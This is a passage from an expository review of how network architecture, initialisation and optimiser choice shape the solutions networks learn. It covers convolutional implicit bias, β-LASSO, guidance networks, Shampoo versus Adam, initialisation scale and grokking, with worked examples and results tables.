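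This is the *largest-margin* solution, which puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. For a convolutional network with $L$ layers, the constraints are the same but the quantity to minimise is

$$\lVert \hat\beta \rVert_{2/L} = \Big( \sum_k |\hat\beta_k|^{2/L} \Big)^{L/2}.$$

Here $\hat\beta$ is the Fourier transform of $\beta$, which lists the strengths of the waves that add up to $\beta$. With two layers, the formula is the sum of the absolute strengths. Minimising it favours solutions that use few frequencies, and more layers make this preference stronger. For more than two layers, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point of this minimisation problem, which may not be the best solution.

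For a single training example with label $+1$, made up of two waves with strengths 2 and 1, the largest-margin solution gives $\beta$ the strengths 0.4 and 0.2, while the frequency-sparse solution gives it 0.5 and 0. Both satisfy the constraint exactly, since $0.4 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1$ and $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. For a new input with strengths $-1$ and 4, the first solution outputs 0.4 and the second $-0.5$, so they assign it to different classes.

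The two results have a common origin. In both networks, gradient descent heads towards a stationary point of the problem of reaching a given margin with the smallest total of squared weights. But the same $\beta$ requires different weights in the two architectures. In the fully connected network, the smallest total is $L\lVert\beta\rVert_2^{2/L}$, which depends only on the length of $\beta$. In the convolutional network, each layer multiplies every wave by a separate factor. The cheapest way to get a strength $s$ from $L$ factors is to make each of them $s^{1/L}$, so the smallest total is

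$$L \sum_k |\hat\beta_k|^{2/L}.$$

With two layers, a single wave of strength 1 has a penalty of 2. Two waves of strength 0.71 give a $\beta$ of the same length but have a penalty of 2.83. With four layers, the penalties are 4 and 6.73. A fully connected network favours neither solution, as expected from its rotation symmetry, because a rotation can turn one wave into a mixture of two without changing the length of $\beta$.

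The optimiser also affects which solution a given architecture reaches. In a plain linear model, gradient descent leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, while coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, leads to the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights.

The theorems assume that the loss approaches zero, that the relevant directions converge and that the network has a single output. The filters are also as wide as the input, so the preference for few frequencies comes from weight sharing, not locality. Gunasekar and colleagues expect a related bias, though not exactly the same one, in practical networks with narrow filters, pooling and nonlinear functions.

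### Moving between architectures

The rotation symmetry disappears if the initial weights already reflect the pixel grid. D'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) did this in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions* by training a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and converting it partway through into a fully connected network. The converted network initially computes the same function, but further training can change every weight separately, including those that convolution fixes at zero.

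The convolutional network reached about 72% test accuracy after 150 epochs (passes through the training set). A fully connected network of the same shape as the converted one, but with ordinary random weights, reached at most 57.5%. The converted networks trained for another 100 epochs, with results that depended on the time of conversion:

- **Before any training**, the final accuracy was about 62.5%. Random weights arranged as a convolution were thus already worth five points.
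- **After about 20 epochs**, the converted network ended up slightly better than the convolutional one.
- **Near the end**, conversion made no difference, because there was little left to learn.

Removing the constraints never made test accuracy fall back to the level of an ordinary fully connected network. The converted networks also stayed close to convolution. The size of the non-local weights divided by the size of all the weights never exceeded 8%, against about 97% in the ordinary network. Weight sharing also remained nearly intact. The non-local weights were useless without the local ones, but they added faint silhouettes of whole objects, which helped when combined with local features.

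D'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that convolution helps mainly early in training, by steering it to a region of good solutions that a fully connected network would not otherwise reach. The cause of the small gain over the convolutional network is less certain, because the converted networks trained with a tenth of the original learning rate, and such a reduction often improves accuracy by itself. Similar results with Adam, which adapts its own step sizes, make it less likely that the lower learning rate explains the whole gain.

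A network can also discover local connections for itself if the optimiser favours sparse weights. Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, first measured what there was to gain, using networks with either one or eight convolutional layers, followed by two fully connected ones. He then removed weight sharing and locality in turn. All the networks were sized so that the fully connected version had about 256 million weights. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 after 4,000 epochs:

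| Connections | Eight layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 89.8% | 87.1% |
| Locally connected | 86.1% | 85.9% |
| Fully connected | 63.6% | 78.6% |

Locality accounts for most of the difference in both columns, and weight sharing adds between one and four points. Without locality, the deeper network is much worse than the shallow one. Training for 4,000 epochs instead of 400 improved the shallow networks by three to six points but hardly changed the deep ones.

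Neyshabur therefore tried to recover locality. His method, β-LASSO, moves weights towards zero during training and sets the smallest to exactly zero, more aggressively than the standard LASSO method. A fully connected network trained this way reached 85.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the locally connected network. The previous record for fully connected networks was 78.6%, with heavy data augmentation and pre-training. The surviving connections were mostly local but more thinly spread than in an ordinary window, so the same number of weights covered a larger area.

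Zeroing individual weights breaks the rotation symmetry, because a rotation turns a list with many zeros into one with few. It doesn't break the symmetry under reordering. The method did equally well when the pixels were shuffled, so it must have learned from the data which pixels belong together. It did not recover weight sharing, which it was not designed to do.

Neyshabur chose sparsity because the architectures that needed fewer weights to fit the training set to a given accuracy also generalised better when all of them had around a billion weights. This fits the earlier evidence that a network's actual number of weights explains little. The number it needs to fit the training set seems more informative, at least for the four architectures he compared.

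A third approach leaves the optimiser and the initial weights alone and adds a term to the loss. In *guidance*, a method from Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024), in *Training the Untrainable*, a target network learns its task while also imitating the internal activity of a guide network with a different architecture:

$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \sum_{\text{layers}} \big(1 - \text{similarity of target and guide}\big).$$

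For each batch of inputs, the method calculates how similar a target layer's outputs are for every pair of inputs, does the same for a guide layer, and compares the two sets of similarities. It doesn't compare the outputs directly because the two networks may have different numbers of units.

The guide's weights never change, and they can be entirely random. A random guide contains no information about the task, so any useful guidance it gives must come from its architecture. Guidance from a ResNet stopped deep fully connected networks from overfitting immediately on ImageNet. It also closed much of the gap between ResNets and plain convolutional networks, which otherwise get worse as they get deeper. A transformer guide made recurrent networks better at copying, and a recurrent guide made transformers better at parity. Many of these gains appeared even with untrained guides.

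Subramaniam and colleagues also disconnected the guide early in training, and the fully connected network still avoided its usual overfitting. Like the conversion experiment, this suggests that good starting points for fully connected networks exist and that ordinary random initialisation does not produce them. The method is not yet a practical replacement for choosing a suitable architecture. The researchers did not train to convergence or tune their settings carefully, and they describe the guided networks' accuracy as too low to be useful.

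### The same network with another optimiser

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed and too little by the solutions they find. Most optimisers fit the form

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, P\, \nabla L(\theta),$$

where the matrix $P$, the *preconditioner*, rescales the gradient. In plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, $P$ is the identity. In AdamW, a variant of Adam, it is diagonal and scales the step for each weight separately. In Shampoo, it also has entries off the diagonal, which account for how changing one weight affects the gradient of another.

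To compare the three optimisers, the researchers trained a network with one hidden layer on three tasks in a row, each using the MNIST digits with the pixels shuffled differently. All three optimisers started from identical weights and had separately tuned settings, and training on each task stopped when test error was lowest. Averaged over ten runs, the networks trained with Shampoo had the best final accuracy across the three tasks, because they forgot less of the earlier ones. Their hidden units' activity also occupied fewer dimensions.

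In a second test, a network was trained on the digits 0 and 1 for one epoch, then 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, and a lower learning rate didn't help. With Shampoo, it still had some accuracy on earlier pairs. Pascanu and colleagues suggest that SGD and Adam overshoot because they treat weights independently, and that correcting the overshoot spreads what the network learns over more dimensions than necessary, so new tasks interfere with more of it. The experiments are small, and their results fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

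An engineer can sometimes obtain the same bias from either the architecture or the optimiser. A method called power-propagation replaces each weight $\theta$ with a power of another number, for example $\theta = \varphi^2$ if $\theta$ is positive. A small gradient step on $\varphi$ then changes $\theta$ by

$$-4\eta\,\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}.$$

A weight of 0.01 moves a hundred times more slowly than a weight of 1 with the same gradient, so small weights tend to stay small and the solution is sparse. Multiplying each step by the size of the weight has the same effect without altering the network. Similarly, in the two-layer linear convolutional network, each wave's strength is a product of two factors, so strong waves grow faster than weak ones. This helps explain why training ends with few waves.

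Pascanu and colleagues acknowledge that if architecture and optimiser are interchangeable, an engineer could put every bias into the architecture. But they argue that some biases are easier to express in the optimiser, and that people who adapt a large pre-trained model usually can't change its architecture. They also warn against choosing an architecture by what it can represent. Recurrent networks can in theory carry out any computation, but vanishing gradients may prevent gradient descent from finding many of those computations.

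The optimiser may also explain the effect of width. A larger network has more solutions, so one is more likely to be close to the starting weights. Gradient descent tends to find nearby solutions, and if the initial weights are small, these have small weights too. An algorithm that did not favour nearby solutions would not benefit, which fits Peleg and Hein's finding that width helps trained networks more than randomly drawn ones.

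Comparisons of optimisers can mislead because one network may be further along in training than another, so *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares networks at the same training loss. It uses a family of optimisers that divide each step by $v^p$, where $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient. With $p = 0$, the method is SGD with momentum, and with $p = 1/2$ it is close to Adam. If two weights have steady gradients of 10 and 1, their steps differ by a factor of 10 when $p = 0$ and are equal when $p = 1/2$.

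In controlled tests, most of the effect of the learning rate disappeared when runs were compared at the same training loss, but $p$ still affected which parts of the network changed most. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, $p$ also affected which images remained difficult. Larger values lowered the loss on most images but could raise it on the hardest ones. Changing $p$ therefore changes the course of training, not just its speed.

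### How long the starting weights matter

If the optimiser can steer training so strongly, it may also erase the preferences that a network has before training. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured this by training ResNets on CIFAR-10 from initial weights of different sizes, with the largest 25 times the smallest. The *spread* is the difference in test accuracy between the best and worst initial sizes. With nine layers and batches of 128 images, it was:

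| Training procedure | Spread in percentage points |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001, 300 epochs | 26.5 |
| AdamW, same learning rate and epochs | 4.7 |
| Adam, same learning rate and epochs | 4.3 |
| Muon, same learning rate and epochs | 4.0 |
| Well-tuned SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 0.0 |

In the first row, every network fitted at least 99.5% of the training examples, yet test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left the spread almost unchanged. The well-tuned procedure also used momentum, data augmentation and *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. It reached 94.2% test accuracy, the highest in the study.

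A model with two weights shows how training can preserve a trace of its start. Suppose the network computes $abx$ and the loss is $(abx - y)^2$. With very small steps,

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -2(abx-y)\,bx, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -2(abx-y)\,ax,$$

so $a\,\frac{da}{dt} = b\,\frac{db}{dt}$ and the difference $a^2 - b^2$ never changes. If the product $ab$ has to be 1, a network that starts with equal weights ends at $a = b = 1$, while one that starts with $a^2 - b^2 = 3.75$ can end at $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$. Longer training makes no difference. Weight decay does, because it shrinks $a^2 - b^2$ exponentially, and so do larger steps, noisy batches and adaptive optimisers.

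Das and colleagues therefore measure time by these effects rather than epochs. For SGD without weight decay, the relevant quantity is roughly the number of steps times $\eta^2$, divided by the batch size. This quantity was only about 0.012 after 5,000 epochs at the low learning rate. With batches of 16 images and a learning rate ten times as high, it reached 4.7 in 300 epochs, and the spread fell from 22.8 points to 9.7. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the relevant quantity is the number of steps times $\eta\lambda$. Raising it from 0.94 to 4.7 reduced the spread from 17.4 points to less than one. The formulas come from simplified models, but they predict the order of the results well.

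Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from such effects during training, not from the function prior. Their experiments don't quite establish this. Batch normalisation largely cancels the size of the weights that precede it, so networks with large and small initial weights probably start with much the same function prior. But the size of the training steps relative to the weights does change. If multiplying the weights by 25 leaves the function unchanged, it divides the gradient by 25, so each step is 625 times smaller relative to the weights. Large initial weights may therefore have led to low accuracy because the features hardly changed during training. The study is good evidence that a modern training procedure makes the *scale* of the initial weights irrelevant, at least for ResNets on CIFAR-10. It doesn't settle whether the architecture's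 preference among functions still affects which solution is reached.

### When a constraint fits the task

In *grokking*, a network fits its training examples early, stays near chance on new ones for a long time and then improves rapidly. The network can represent the solution that generalises, and training eventually finds it, so the length of the delay can be used to measure how an architectural change affects how easily training reaches that solution. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, used this delay to test a constraint on small transformers that matches some tasks and not others.

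One task is addition modulo 113, where the network is trained on 30% of all pairs of numbers and must predict the sums of the rest. Transformers usually solve it by placing the numbers around circles and adding angles, much as you would add hours on a clock. This method needs only the directions of the network's internal vectors, not their lengths. Yildirim therefore rescaled these vectors to length 1 before and after every attention and fully connected step, and limited the size of the output scores. This is a hard bias, because the network can no longer store information in a vector's length.

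A contrasting task is to combine two rearrangements of five objects. The order matters here, and networks that solve this task don't use simple circles. Every configuration had ten runs with different random weights. The table gives the average number of epochs before the successful runs generalised:

| Task | Ordinary transformer | Constrained transformer without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 54,160 | 2,480 |
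| Multiplication modulo 113 | 28,220 | 2,200 |
| Rearrangements of five objects | 39,900 (8 of 10 runs) | No run succeeded in 100,000 |

On addition and multiplication, the constraint removed the delay, so training and test accuracy rose together. The constrained networks used waves of a few frequencies, like the ordinary ones, so they found the usual solution sooner. On rearrangements, the constrained networks fitted the training examples perfectly but stayed near chance on the test examples. This suggests that the constraint did more than make training more stable, since greater stability should have helped on all three tasks.

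The constrained network may be able to represent a solution that training failed to find under these particular settings, including the fixed limit on the output scores. Its vectors have 128 dimensions, which leaves many possible directions even at a fixed length, and Yildirim doesn't claim that the constraint and the task are fundamentally incompatible.

Yildirim also tried giving every position equal attention, because $a + b$ doesn't depend on order. This removed the delay on addition in an otherwise ordinary transformer. It did not speed up learning on rearrangements, though ordinary transformers with equal attention still reached about 99% accuracy on them. They must have got the order of the two inputs from elsewhere, presumably the position encoding, so equal attention was a weaker assumption than it seems.

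The size of the benefit depended on the optimiser. Raising the learning rate sixfold cut the ordinary transformer's delay on addition from 54,160 epochs to 7,800. At this higher rate, the constrained network needed 820 epochs. Adding weight decay raised this to 1,560, even though weight decay is a standard remedy for grokking in ordinary transformers. Weight decay normally helps by keeping the weights from growing, but here the architecture already limited the sizes that matter, and the extra shrinking was counterproductive.
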